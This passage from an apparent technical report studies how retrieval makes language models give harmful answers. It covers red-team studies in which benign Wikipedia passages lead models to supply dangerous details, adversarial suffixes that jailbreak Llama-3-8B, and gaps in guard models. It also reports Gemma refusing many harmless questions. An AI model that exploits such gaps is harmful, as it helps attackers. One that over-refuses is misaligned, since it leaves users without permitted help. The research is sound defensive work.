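A related fault appeared within a week. According to xAI's account, quoted in Willison (2025), when people asked the new Grok 4 for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as the answer. Grok's earlier output had become part of the web, and a later version retrieved it as a fact about itself. xAI changed the instructions again, this time to require that answers come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of past Grok, Musk or xAI (The Decoder, *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*, 2025). This addresses questions about Grok's own opinions but not other bad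 claims that a search might return.

In the ADL's tests six months later, Grok scored 21 out of 100, the lowest of the six models, while Claude scored 80, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*. The results suggest that Grok still handled extremist material badly, but they can't show whether it had improved because there is no matching score from before July 2025.

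### Unsafe answers from safe passages

Retrieving from Wikipedia can also make a model's answers more dangerous, even though it is a much tamer source than X. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions from nine datasets. The questions covered 16 categories, including malware, fraud and tailored financial advice.

The corpus was English Wikipedia as of June 2024, cut into about 20 million passages. For each question, BM25, a keyword-based retriever, found five passages, and each model was instructed to answer only from those. Each model also answered every question without passages. Llama Guard 2, a guard model from Meta, then classified each answer as safe or unsafe. Its labels matched those of a second automated judge 85% of the time.

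The researchers also judged the passages, counting one as unsafe only if Llama Guard 2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B both flagged it as containing a harmful answer. They checked the flagged passages by hand. Of the sets of five, 5.3% contained at least one unsafe passage. The last column of the table combines the previous two, weighted by how often each kind of set occurred.

| Model | Unsafe answers, no passages | Unsafe answers, safe passages | Unsafe answers, unsafe passages | Unsafe answers, all sets |
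|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
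| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |

Unsafe passages made unsafe answers far more likely, but there were few of them. For Llama-3-8B, the calculation is

$$0.947\times7.9\%+0.053\times31.5\%\approx7.48\%+1.67\%\approx9.2\%$$

$$\frac{7.48}{7.48+1.67}\approx81.8\%$$

With passages, the model gave about 510 unsafe answers, roughly 420 of them when none of the passages contained anything harmful. Without passages, it gave about 17.

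If a perfect filter had replaced every unsafe set with a safe one, and the rate for the affected questions had then matched the rate for the others, the overall rate would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%. Even this drop may be an overestimate, because many of the affected questions were about malware, and the model might have answered those more readily whatever it retrieved.

An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. In some, the model repurposed information from the passages. For example, when asked how to evade the police in a car chase, one model turned a passage about officers using GPS trackers into advice for the driver. In others, the model added harmful details from its own training, although it was instructed to use only the passages. It hadn't given those details when it answered without passages.

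The suspected cause is a mismatch with safety training. Developers mostly train models to refuse harmful questions that arrive alone, but a retrieval system prompts them to summarise documents, which looks like ordinary office work. Once the model starts answering, it draws on all the information it has to be helpful. A single passage was enough to change a model's behaviour, and more passages tended to make it worse.

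A further test fits this account. The researchers paired harmless questions with random passages, so a model relying only on the passages should get nothing right. Phi-3 still answered 28.8% correctly from memory, but Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly. Llama-3-8B therefore normally kept to its passages, which makes its additions to the harmful answers more surprising.

Gemma's low figures for unsafe answers are misleading, because it also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages. It was often failing at the task in a way that looked like caution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better example of a safe reader, because it answered 78% of those harmless questions correctly and still gave few unsafe answers. Zephyr lacks the other models' safety training, so its safety had little room to decline.

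The absolute rates depend on what counts as unsafe. The test treats personal legal and financial advice as harmful, but An and colleagues accept that a system built on legal statutes might properly answer legal questions. A guard model may also be more likely to flag a harmless summary of how famous malware worked than a refusal. That could inflate the rates measured with retrieval, though probably not enough to explain a thirtyfold rise.

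Testing the model without retrieval can also overstate the risk of harmful answers. An and colleagues used software to find strings of text that, when added to a harmful question, made Llama-3-8B answer it. Most of these strings stopped working when the model also received retrieved passages.

### Tests on newer models

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) also found lower safety scores when models could search Wikipedia or the web, including in versions of Gemma from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The larger versions were safer overall but still scored lower with retrieval.

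Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, separated the possible causes by controlling which passages the models received. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: no passages, passages that included the answer, passages on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless passages. All the passages came from Wikipedia. The table shows how often the models gave the correct answer to a harmful question.

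| Model | No passages | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

When the answer was in the passages, every model became much more likely to give it. Three guard models separately judged whether the responses were harmful. Passages on the same topic that lacked the answer did not raise the rate of harmful responses for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, but they raised it slightly for Phi and clearly for Qwen. In one case, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse a chemical agent when it had no passages. When it was given passages about related subjects, its response began by stating that they didn't contain the answer, then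 listed the steps.

Random passages gave the safest results, but partly because models declined for lack of information. Phi, for example, had refused a question about causing fatal car accidents because it was dangerous. Given passages about gardening, it replied only that they didn't cover the subject. An operator who counts both replies as safe refusals may overestimate the model's safety, because it might answer the question once someone adds a document that covers the subject.

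*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found a more general effect. The study paired 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages, sorted by whether the page opposed the harmful act or helped with it. Eight open models had to open a page and use its contents to carry out the request. GPT-4o scored the harmfulness of each response from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

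The average was 1.80 without a page, 2.91 with a page that helped with the act and 2.25 with one that warned against it. Pages on unrelated subjects lowered it to 1.72. The warning page often lacked the harmful details, and masking subject-specific words made models refuse again. So the page seems to have prompted the models to use what they already knew, much as An and colleagues suspected.

The two 2026 studies disagree less than they seem to. Four of the eight models in Nawal and colleagues' test belong to the Qwen2.5 family. With warning pages, those four models' scores rose by an average of 0.70 points, compared with 0.20 for the other four, and Gemma-3-12B's score didn't rise at all. Qwen-2.5-7B was unusually vulnerable in both studies. Among six commercial models, the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet rose by less than 0.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's score rose by 0.61.

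Even these models are behind the current ones. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial systems because the questions would have broken the providers' terms. Models differ so much that an operator should test the exact model it plans to use, with passages from its own corpus.

### Screening passages before the reader gets them

If a guard model removes a hateful passage, the reader can't repeat it or copy its tone. Screening is much less effective when the reader uses harmless passages to produce a harmful answer, because the guard model has no reason to remove them. In the calculation for Llama-3-8B, perfect screening would have prevented only about one unsafe answer in seven.

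Real screening also makes many mistakes. Nawal and colleagues ran their pages through Llama Guard 3, which flagged only 39.4% of those that directly helped with a harmful act. It also flagged 18.8% of those that warned against one. Developers train guard models mainly on conversations, and Llama Guard 2 often gave false alarms on documents in tests by An and colleagues.

The guard did better when it judged the request and the page together, stopping 86.1% of the harmful pairs and none of 488 harmless ones. When the researchers replaced each harmful request with a neutral one to summarise the page, it stopped only 35.0% of the pairs. The guard was mostly reacting to the request, which an operator could screen with less computation before searching.

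Giving the reader less text helped only a little. Summaries still cover dangerous subjects such as explosives, and they left harmfulness 0.58 points above the level without retrieval. Short passages chosen by keyword left it 0.88 points above, about the same as whole pages in the main test.

### Quoting without endorsing

Some toxic passages have to reach the reader because the question is about them. The answer should then make clear whose words they are. Suppose again that someone asks the library's system what people think of the evening language class, and the only opinion in the corpus is the forum post.

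| Answer | Treatment of the post |
|---|---|
| The class attracts the wrong sort of person. | Endorses it |
| Some residents feel the class attracts the wrong sort of person. | Attributes it, but to more people than wrote it |
| One anonymous forum post insults the people who attend. The library has no other comments on the class. | Attributes it accurately and describes the tone |

Attributing a false claim to its source is not enough. Adding "According to Richard Lynn" would improve an answer about a country's IQ, but most users don't know who Lynn was, so the answer also needs to explain that scientists reject his figures.

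An operator can instruct the reader to treat each passage as a claim by its author, to name the source of any claim about a group of people, and never to imitate a passage's tone. The reader can follow these instructions only if each passage comes with its source and date, so the index has to store both. Describing abuse in general terms also helps, unless the user needs the exact words.

None of the studies above measured how well such instructions work. xAI's experiments show that a line or two can have a large effect, though in that case the effect was harmful. An and colleagues' models often failed to follow a plain instruction to use only the documents. Instructions are easy to add and worth having, but an operator can't depend on them to stop someone who wants a dangerous answer.

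The order of retrieval and request also affects harmfulness. When Nawal and colleagues had the models open the page for a harmless request and only then gave them the harmful one, average harmfulness fell from 2.66 to 2.44. Pasting the page into the prompt gave 2.47. They think a model that has already begun a harmful task by opening a page is less likely to refuse. A conventional system avoids that part of the problem because it retrieves passages before it calls the reader.

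### Safety training with retrieved text

An and colleagues recommend that developers include retrieved passages in safety training. A training example could combine a harmful question with five relevant Wikipedia passages and a refusal. The training would also need examples that pair harmless questions and alarming passages with full answers, or the model might learn to refuse whenever a passage mentions a bomb.

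This is the only safeguard here that addresses the suspected cause, but An and colleagues didn't test it. Nawal and colleagues mention related work on rewarding models during training according to their search queries. That could stop an agent from looking for dangerous material, but it wouldn't help when the software or the user chooses the page. Most operators rent their reader model and can't retrain it, but they can choose one that stays safe when given passages, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly did.

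### Guard models on the finished answer

A guard model can also check the answer before the user gets it, regardless of whether a harmful detail came from a passage or from the model's training. Nawal and colleagues tested this with Llama Guard 3. With the filter, 5.1% of requests with a page and 3.6% of requests without one still produced a harmful answer. In the main test, which had no filter, the figures were 47.1% and 28.7%.

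The filter also flagged 21% to 25% of harmless answers as harmful, a false-positive rate too high for a public service. However, every request in the test was harmful, so the harmless answers were probably refusals or cautious partial replies on dangerous subjects. The rate would surely be much lower for ordinary questions, such as those about opening hours.

Different guard models catch different things. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, three of them judged the same answers.

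| Subject of the question | Flagged by Llama Guard | Flagged by ShieldGemma | Flagged by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 8.2% | 26.0% | 23.0% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |
| All subjects | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |

ShieldGemma would be a poor choice for a bank worried about scams, since it flagged almost no answers about them. One reason is that its policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content but don't list fraud. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted an answer as harmful if at least two of the three guards flagged it. An operator could do the same but would have to run all three.

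Builders also have to decide whether to give the guard the retrieved passages. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) tested three Llama Guard models and two of OpenAI's open models on more than 6,000 harmful queries. Adding retrieved documents changed some of the guards' verdicts, and general-purpose fixes helped only slightly. But without the passages, a guard can't check whether a slur in the answer is an accurate quotation. One option is for the guard to judge the answer alone first, then use the passages only to check quotations in the answers it flags.

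A guard model trained to detect hate speech and dangerous instructions may still let through a politely worded false statement about a country's average IQ, so the system also needs to check whether its sources are reliable.

### Guards at four stages of a research agent

Operators can combine these checks. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) puts guards at four points in an agent that writes research reports: the user's request, the agent's plan, the sources it finds and the final report. For requests, plans and reports, the guard rates any problem from 1 to 3. A rating of 3 normally stops the work. For lower ratings, the guard edits the text and the agent continues. If the guard's confidence is low, a person decides.

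The evaluation of DeepResearchGuard used 828 requests. Some were harmful, some were harmless but worded to look harmful, and some were malformed or so large that they could overload the agent. The main safety score is defence success, and over-refusal is the rate at which the system wrongly refuses harmless requests.

| Model running the agent | Defence success, no guards | Defence success, with guards | Over-refusal, no guards | Over-refusal, with guards |
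|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 54.0% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.4% | 61.0% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 45.7% | 58.1% | 15.2% | 6.6% |
| o4-mini | 32.4% | 53.7% | 13.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 47.3% | 57.4% | 15.7% | 6.2% |

Defence success rose by an average of 16.5 percentage points, and over-refusal fell for every model except GPT-4o. Even so, around two-fifths of the defences still failed.

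With o4-mini running the agent, the guard on requests contributed 12.7 of the 21.3 points gained. The guard on plans added 3.4, the one on sources 1.7 and the one on reports 3.6. Screening sources was the weakest part by far. In one measure, GPT-5, the best model for this task, detected 35% of the bad sources, and o4-mini detected 12%. The guard on reports rarely raised false alarms but missed between 41% and 61% of problems, depending on the model.

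A guard model can stop more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. With GPT-5 as the guard, defence success was 62.5% and over-refusal was 5.9%, both better than with o4-mini. GPT-4o refused the fewest harmless requests, at 3.7%, and stopped about as many harmful ones as o4-mini.

### People who need to read about abuse

Filters designed to protect the public can also block people who have a legitimate need for harmful text. Historians need to read propaganda, moderators need to see the content they review, and someone who has received threats may need the exact words for the police. Developers can easily overlook these users in testing, because most benchmarks are based on the assumption that nobody should get an answer to a harmful question.

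The evidence suggests that the objection is sound. Llama Guard 3 flagged nearly a fifth of the pages that warned against harm, which a victim or a teacher might be looking for. As in redaction, even a low rate of false alarms can block many harmless answers. If 100 of 100,000 daily questions would lead to harmful answers, a guard that stopped 80 of those and wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would block 999 harmless answers. More than nine in ten of the answers it blocked would be harmless.

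An operator often doesn't have to block hateful text completely. The system could describe an abusive post, name its source and let the user choose to open the original. A historian would then get a Nazi leaflet with its date and author, and the answer would not sound as if the system agreed with it. Moderators can have a separate setting linked to their accounts, as in the library's case, so that they don't have to override a filter each time. Someone being harassed usually has no such account, so a public system should be able to show people what others have posted about them, perhaps with a warning first and information on how to report it.

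Dangerous instructions need a stricter rule, because attribution doesn't make them less useful to an attacker. A historian of chemical warfare can learn who used a gas, when, and with what effect without learning how to make it. Some specialists need more than that. Indira Saravanan and Fraser point out that appropriate information differs for an intelligence officer, an ordinary adult and a schoolchild, and that each use needs its own assessment. A service that can't tell these users apart has to apply the same limits on dangerous instructions to all of them, and will sometimes refuse a specialist with a good reason to ask.

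## Setting stricter rules for health, law and other sensitive subjects

A public question-answering service usually can't distinguish a doctor from a patient, but it can often detect a medical question and apply stricter rules to it than to a question about opening hours. This is worth the effort because the same kind of exposure does much more damage in some subjects than in others.

### Why some exposures do more damage

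If a question-answering system reveals a patient's diagnosis, the patient can't change it as they could a phone number. A medical record ties intimate facts to a name, a birth date and an address, and many of those facts stay true for life. Court files tie the same identifying details to debts, divorces and criminal charges, including charges that didn't lead to a conviction. They also name people who had no choice about appearing in them, such as witnesses and victims.

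Some people now connect their medical records to a chatbot. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026) mentions two such services, OpenAI's ChatGPT Health and a set of health tools for Anthropic's Claude. Patients are entitled to information about themselves, so most of these answers don't violate anyone's privacy. But a medical record can also describe other people, such as a parent with an inherited illness, and anyone who picks up the patient's unlocked phone can ask the same questions.

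The damage from harmful content depends on who reads the answer. A description of a suicide method upsets many readers, but it can endanger someone who is already considering suicide. British reporting guidelines restrict such details for this reason.

Tobitt (2026), in *Google AI Overviews give 'incredibly worrying' prominence to suicide method*, describes how Google's search engine breached these guidelines. AI Overviews are summaries that Google's Gemini model writes from retrieved web pages, and they appear above the ordinary results. After a man's death in the summer of 2026, people who searched for news of him saw the method in the opening lines of the overview. The details came from news reports that had rarely made them so prominent, and some publishers appeared to have since removed them.

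Restricting the corpus to established newspapers wouldn't have prevented this, because the overview drew on such papers. Their editors had mostly kept the method out of the opening lines, but the overview put it there. A rule for this subject therefore has to cover what an answer may contain as well as its sources.

### Turning caution into rules

The operator has to choose in advance how the system should respond to each subject, because an instruction to use it with caution doesn't settle what should happen when somebody asks about an overdose. Suppose the library adds official guides to health and housing law, and notes from a weekly session where volunteers advise tenants.

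| Choice | How the library might apply it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the subject | Flag questions about suicide, medicines, eviction and court cases | Clinicians, lawyers and crisis charities |
| Restrict the sources | Answer eviction questions from the official guides, never from the session notes | Whoever is responsible for the notes |
| Require more evidence | Give a dose only if an approved page states it for the patient's age group | A pharmacist or doctor |
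| Show the source alone | Display the official page on eviction notices without a summary | A librarian who has read the page |
| Decline | Refuse to say whether a named person attended a session | The library's managers, in a published rule |
| Pass to a person | Offer a crisis line or an appointment with an adviser | The service that will answer, together with the user |

The builders have to make these rules work, but few of them know enough to set them, such as which medicines are dangerous in small amounts or what a tenant's notes may reveal. The reader model is also poorly suited to setting them, because it may give different answers each time. Passing a question to a human adviser discloses it to that person, who in a small town may be a volunteer and the tenant's neighbour. The system should therefore offer the adviser's contact details and let the user decide whether to use them.

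Limits on extraction can vary by subject in the same way. A clinic could set a strict similarity limit for questions that search patients' past conversations and a looser one for questions that search its public leaflets. It would have to accept less useful answers under the strict limit.

The companies that run the largest systems currently write their own lists of sensitive subjects, but people disagree about who should. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) note in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that Google withholds overviews on sensitive and dangerous topics but doesn't publish its criteria. In November 2026, 115 British health organisations asked the government to bring AI companies, regulators and patient groups together to agree minimum standards. The organisations also want guidance on the high-risk topics for which systems should direct people to trusted information and support, according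 to the Patient Information Forum's *Health organisations raise concerns over AI-generated health information*.

The forum has a stake in the outcome because the letter proposes building on the forum's own quality mark, but its argument for shared rules is still good. If the list is public, a charity can point out that it omits eating disorders, for example, whereas outsiders can find gaps in Google's list only by running searches. Publishing the list might help someone seeking dangerous instructions to word a question so that it avoids the listed topics, but most people who ask about their health are not trying to evade a safeguard.

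### Google's changes to AI Overviews since 2024

Google began showing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States in May 2024, and people were soon sharing screenshots of strange answers. Google's *AI Overviews*, a company post from that month, describes some of the dozen or more changes that followed. Google limited the use of forum posts and other user-generated content in answers that could give misleading advice. It also restricted which searches produce an overview and added further restrictions for health searches.

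Google said that many of the screenshots were fake and that the overviews about smoking while pregnant, depression and leaving dogs in cars never appeared. It accepted that some overviews had repeated sarcastic forum posts, such as one recommending glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Google has an interest in disowning the worst examples, and outsiders can't inspect its records. But a screenshot that nobody reproduced at the time is too weak to use as evidence, so the depression example shouldn't count against the system.

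Google also reported finding a breach of its content policies in fewer than one in every 7 million unique searches that produced an overview. This figure includes only the breaches Google found, using its own definition of harmful content. It counts each search once, however many people made it, so it doesn't measure how many people saw a harmful answer.

The cut in health overviews was short-lived. By 25 June 2024, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Showing More Health Related AI Overviews* (2024) had reported that they were back, though not for more serious subjects such as heart attacks and cancer. This was one writer's impression from a number of searches, and no study had yet measured it.

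For an investigation published in January 2026, the Guardian newspaper showed AI Overviews on health to charities and medical experts. Search Engine Journal's *The Guardian* summarises the findings. Stephen Buckley of the mental health charity Mind said that some overviews about psychosis and eating disorders gave "very dangerous advice" and could lead people to avoid seeking help. A pancreatic cancer charity said that following the overviews' advice to avoid high-fat foods could leave patients too weak for treatment.

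Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that the overviews linked to reputable sources and recommended expert advice, and that the vast majority of overviews were accurate. It told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found the information not inaccurate in many instances. Even if the clinicians were right, their finding doesn't fully answer Mind's objection, because an accurate statement about weight loss can still harm somebody with an eating disorder.

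Google then removed the overviews for two searches about normal results in liver tests. Gizmodo checked both and found excerpts from ordinary search results in their place. But slightly different wording could still bring up an overview, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google Pulls AI Health Summaries After Concerns over Misleading Information*. In 2024 Google had said it preferred to make changes that help broad sets of searches rather than fix searches one at a time. These removals look like individual fixes, and somebody worried about a liver test is unlikely to type the exact phrase a newspaper tested.

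Replacing an AI-generated overview with an excerpt from a source isn't necessarily safer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, examined 1,508 real searches about pregnancy and baby care. Only 11% of the overviews included a medical safeguard, as did only 7% of the featured snippets, the excerpts that Google displays above its other results. Showing an excerpt instead helps only if someone has chosen a source that contains the warning.

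Google also dropped What People Suggest, a feature that used AI to organise health advice from online discussions. It told the Guardian that the decision had nothing to do with safety or quality, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Removes ‘What People Suggest,’ Expands Health AI Tools* (2026). The removal therefore isn't good evidence that Google has become stricter about forum posts.

### Health answers in September 2026

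In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions between 16 and 18 September. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which doctors listed what a good answer to each question should include and avoid. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

That is far above the rate for searches in general. In March and April, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches and got overviews for 13.7% of them overall and 64.7% of those worded as questions. Half of the HealthBench questions were more than 30 words long, and most searches are much shorter. Any restrictions Google applies to health evidently seldom stop it from answering someone who describes a problem in detail.

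Where the doctors had anticipated a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim, 22.2% of the overviews contained it. This figure leaves out questions for which the doctors listed no such claim, so it is not the rate for all health questions. It also counts mere errors together with dangerous advice. The use of GPT-4.1 as the grader is a minor concern, since it agreed with doctors slightly more than they agreed with one another.

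Agnoli and colleagues also sorted the questions by how much harm a poor answer could do. The share of overviews that cited no sources was 6.4% in the low-risk group, 8.1% in the middle group and 17.6% in the high-risk group, which included possible emergencies. A rule that requires more evidence for dangerous subjects should produce the opposite pattern. If Google had withheld every overview that cited nothing, it would have withheld 327 of 3,481, or about 9%.

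Such a rule would make answers easier to check, but it might not make them much safer. The study found no relation between an overview's accuracy and how well the cited pages supported its statements. The model can repeat harmful advice from a cited page or give sound advice it learned in training. For dangerous subjects, the operator therefore needs to check both the advice itself and whether the cited pages support it.

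Systems designed for health can still have safety problems. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a study in *Nature* of a Google agent for personal health questions. The agent outperformed the general Gemini model, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps.

### Recognising a person in crisis

Common Sense Media's *Google Search* (2026) reports tests of how two Google features, AI Overview and AI Mode, respond to young people in distress. AI Mode lets users hold a conversation with the search engine. Between May and July 2026, testers used accounts registered to children aged 11 and 15. For each feature, they identified 214 messages that clearly called for a crisis line or a referral to medical care, and recorded how often the feature gave one. They also reported results by subject.

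| Subject of the message | AI Overview gave a referral | AI Mode gave a referral |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 47% | 89% |
| Eating disorders | 38% | 65% |
| Substance use | 63% | 77% |
| All messages that called for a referral | 58% | 77% |

AI Overview responded appropriately to 71% of explicit statements about suicide, but to only about half of indirect ones, such as saying there is no point in doing anything. AI Mode gave a referral in 96% of cases involving suicidal thoughts. For mania, AI Overview's rate was 11%.

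AI Mode did better partly because it used the earlier messages in a session. After several searches about extreme weight loss, a tester asked about a mark on the skin. AI Overview listed ordinary skin complaints, while AI Mode connected the mark with the earlier searches and urged emergency care. A system that judges each question alone will miss cases like this. But a record of someone's searches about an eating disorder is sensitive, so the operator should delete it when the session ends unless the user chooses to keep it.

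*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on other research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer people to help. In the Google tests, both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. The operator has to ring each helpline number regularly, and it would be sensible to display the number from a fixed list instead of letting the model write it.

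Withholding the generated answer can also make things worse. When a tester wrote about feeling like a burden to their family, AI Mode produced no answer and returned a list of links. Two led to forums where people discuss their own suicidal thoughts. Some forums may comfort a person in that state, but nobody had chosen these for that purpose. For subjects this dangerous, the operator should replace the retriever's ordinary results with a short, fixed set of pages that a crisis charity has read.

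Google disputed the assessment. In a statement quoted in *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026), it called the searches contrived and ambiguous and said it couldn't reproduce many of the answers. It added that its search tools show disclaimers, web links and crisis lines on sensitive subjects. Google had also told the testers that it had changed how it handles some of the messages, but the testers hadn't checked this before publishing.

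The objection about contrived searches somewhat weakens these percentages as an estimate of how often real users go without help. It does much less to defend the safeguard, because people in distress often write indirectly. Failure to reproduce an answer also proves little, since 43% of repeats gave materially different answers when Common Sense Media ran identical searches about history. Anyone who reports a dangerous answer should therefore save the whole page with the time and the exact search, because the answer may not appear again.

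### When people have no other source of help

Declining to answer reduces the number of harmful answers, but it also leaves people without harmless ones. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers about health, 40 of them harmful. The operator withholds the 200 answers about which the system is least certain, and these include 24 of the harmful ones. The harmful share of the answers that users see falls from 4% to 2%:

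$$\frac{40}{1000}=4\%,\qquad\frac{40-24}{1000-200}=\frac{16}{800}=2\%$$

This leaves 200 questions unanswered, 176 of which would have received a harmless answer, or about seven for every harmful answer prevented. The certainty score is useful here, because withholding 200 answers at random would have removed only about eight harmful ones. But 16 harmful answers remain, all with relatively high certainty scores.

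Let *h* be the average damage from a harmful answer and *r* the average damage from withholding a harmless one. Ignoring any loss to the other 24 people, withholding does more good than harm if

$$24h>176r,\quad\text{or}\quad h>7.3r$$

Withholding an answer is clearly worthwhile if a harmful one could lead to an overdose and the person asking can easily ring a pharmacist instead. It is harder to justify if the harmful answers are merely rude, or if nobody else is available to help. An operator should therefore set a separate threshold for each subject. The benefit of withholding also depends on harmful answers having low certainty scores, so a clinician should check a sample of high-scoring and low-scoring answers before anyone relies on the score.

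People with the fewest alternatives lose the most when a system refuses to answer. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (Menczer, 2026) lists the benefits of AI health answers as plain language, availability at all hours, and better access for people with language or literacy barriers. The Patient Information Forum has worries about AI but agrees that it can help people who struggle to reach the health service. A recent immigrant who can't get an appointment may have no better source at midnight than the library's system.

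Harmful answers hurt these people too, and perhaps more, since they have nobody to correct the advice. Knut Schroeder, a family doctor in Bristol who supports the forum's campaign, warns that patients who rely on AI may delay seeking care for serious symptoms. None of these sources measured what happened to people after a system refused to answer them. Menczer points out that when AI health advice causes harm, no record exists outside the platform. A refusal is probably even harder to trace, because the person may just close the page.

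One of the Common Sense Media tests suggests that refusing to answer can put users at risk. A tester wrote about trying to quit a substance and feeling itchy, nauseous and shaky, which are signs of withdrawal and can be dangerous. AI Overview gave no response, and AI Mode returned a list of links. Someone with these symptoms needs to hear that withdrawal can require urgent medical care, and a system can say so without giving harmful instructions.

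Common Sense Media argues that systems should favour vigilance over precision, because offering crisis support to somebody who doesn't need it does no harm. The research it cites is about asking people whether they have suicidal thoughts, which is slightly different from offering them support. The claim is still plausible when a helpline number appears beside an answer, but much less plausible when the number replaces the answer, for instance when a student researching suicide statistics gets only the helpline number.

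So an operator can refer people to help freely and still refuse few questions. It can withhold the dangerous detail, answer the rest of the question from a specialist-approved source, and display the contact for help in every case. For example, someone with an eviction hearing on Monday morning may ask the library's system for help on Sunday night, when no adviser is available. The system can show the official guide's page on hearings, list the documents to bring, and give the number of any duty adviser at the court, but it shouldn't predict the outcome or quote another tenant's case notes.

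## Testing for exposure and correcting it after release

The library can test whether the system follows a rule against quoting one tenant's case notes to another. It can add notes about a tenant who doesn't exist and then try to get the system to reveal them. This puts no real tenant at risk, and the library knows what to look for in the answers because it wrote the notes.

### Planting invented records

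The notes might say that Tobias Quell owes four months' rent, that his phone number is 07700 900455 and that his case reference is heron-4417-basalt. The case reference is a marker that appears nowhere else, so if it turns up in an answer, the reader model can't have memorised it in training or guessed it. The phone number tests the redaction filter, which probably wouldn't treat the marker as personal data. Britain's telecoms regulator reserves numbers that start with 07700 900 for fiction, so a user who believes the notes and calls the number won't reach anyone.

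The library needs to plant a different record in each place that could hold private or toxic text, such as the personnel folder, the staff phone list and the saved forum posts. The Copilot fault of early 2026 affected only two mail folders, so a record planted in any other folder would not have revealed it.

A script then submits questions from several accounts, such as those of a member of the public, a volunteer and the housing adviser entitled to see the notes. Ordinary questions, such as what to bring to an eviction hearing, show whether the notes come up when nobody is looking for them. Targeted questions, such as how much rent Tobias Quell owes, test whether a user can get the notes deliberately. Some should be follow-up questions in the same conversation, because a system may reveal information in its second answer that it left out of the first.

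For each question, the script records whether the retriever returned the planted passage, whether the passage reached the reader, and whether the answer contained any of the private details. An exact search for the marker is enough for the first two checks. An answer can reveal the debt in different words, so a person or another model also has to read the answers. The table shows how to interpret the results for an account that isn't entitled to the notes.

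| Retrieved | Reached the reader | In the answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The permission filter worked, or the question didn't match the passage |
| Yes | No | No | The search ignored permissions, but a later filter removed the passage |
| Yes | Yes | No | Permissions and screening failed, and only the reader or the final check withheld the details |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Every safeguard failed |
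| No | Yes | Yes or no | The text came attached to another passage or from earlier in the conversation |
| No | No | Yes | The system reused a stored answer, or the log doesn't cover every route |

If the passage never appears, the script should submit the same question from the adviser's account. If the adviser gets the notes, the permission filter probably worked. If not, the test doesn't show whether the filter works, and the system may be blocking people who need the notes.

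A tester who checks only the answers would pass a system that gives the notes to the reader model but doesn't repeat them. Giving the model the notes is still a serious failure, because a differently worded question might draw them out. The library should fix the permissions in the search, since an extra instruction to the model would leave the notes in its input.

### How many questions to ask

Suppose the script asks 300 questions and finds no exposures. If each question has the same chance *p* of causing one, independently of the others, the highest rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is given by

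$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx0.0099\approx\frac{3}{300}$$

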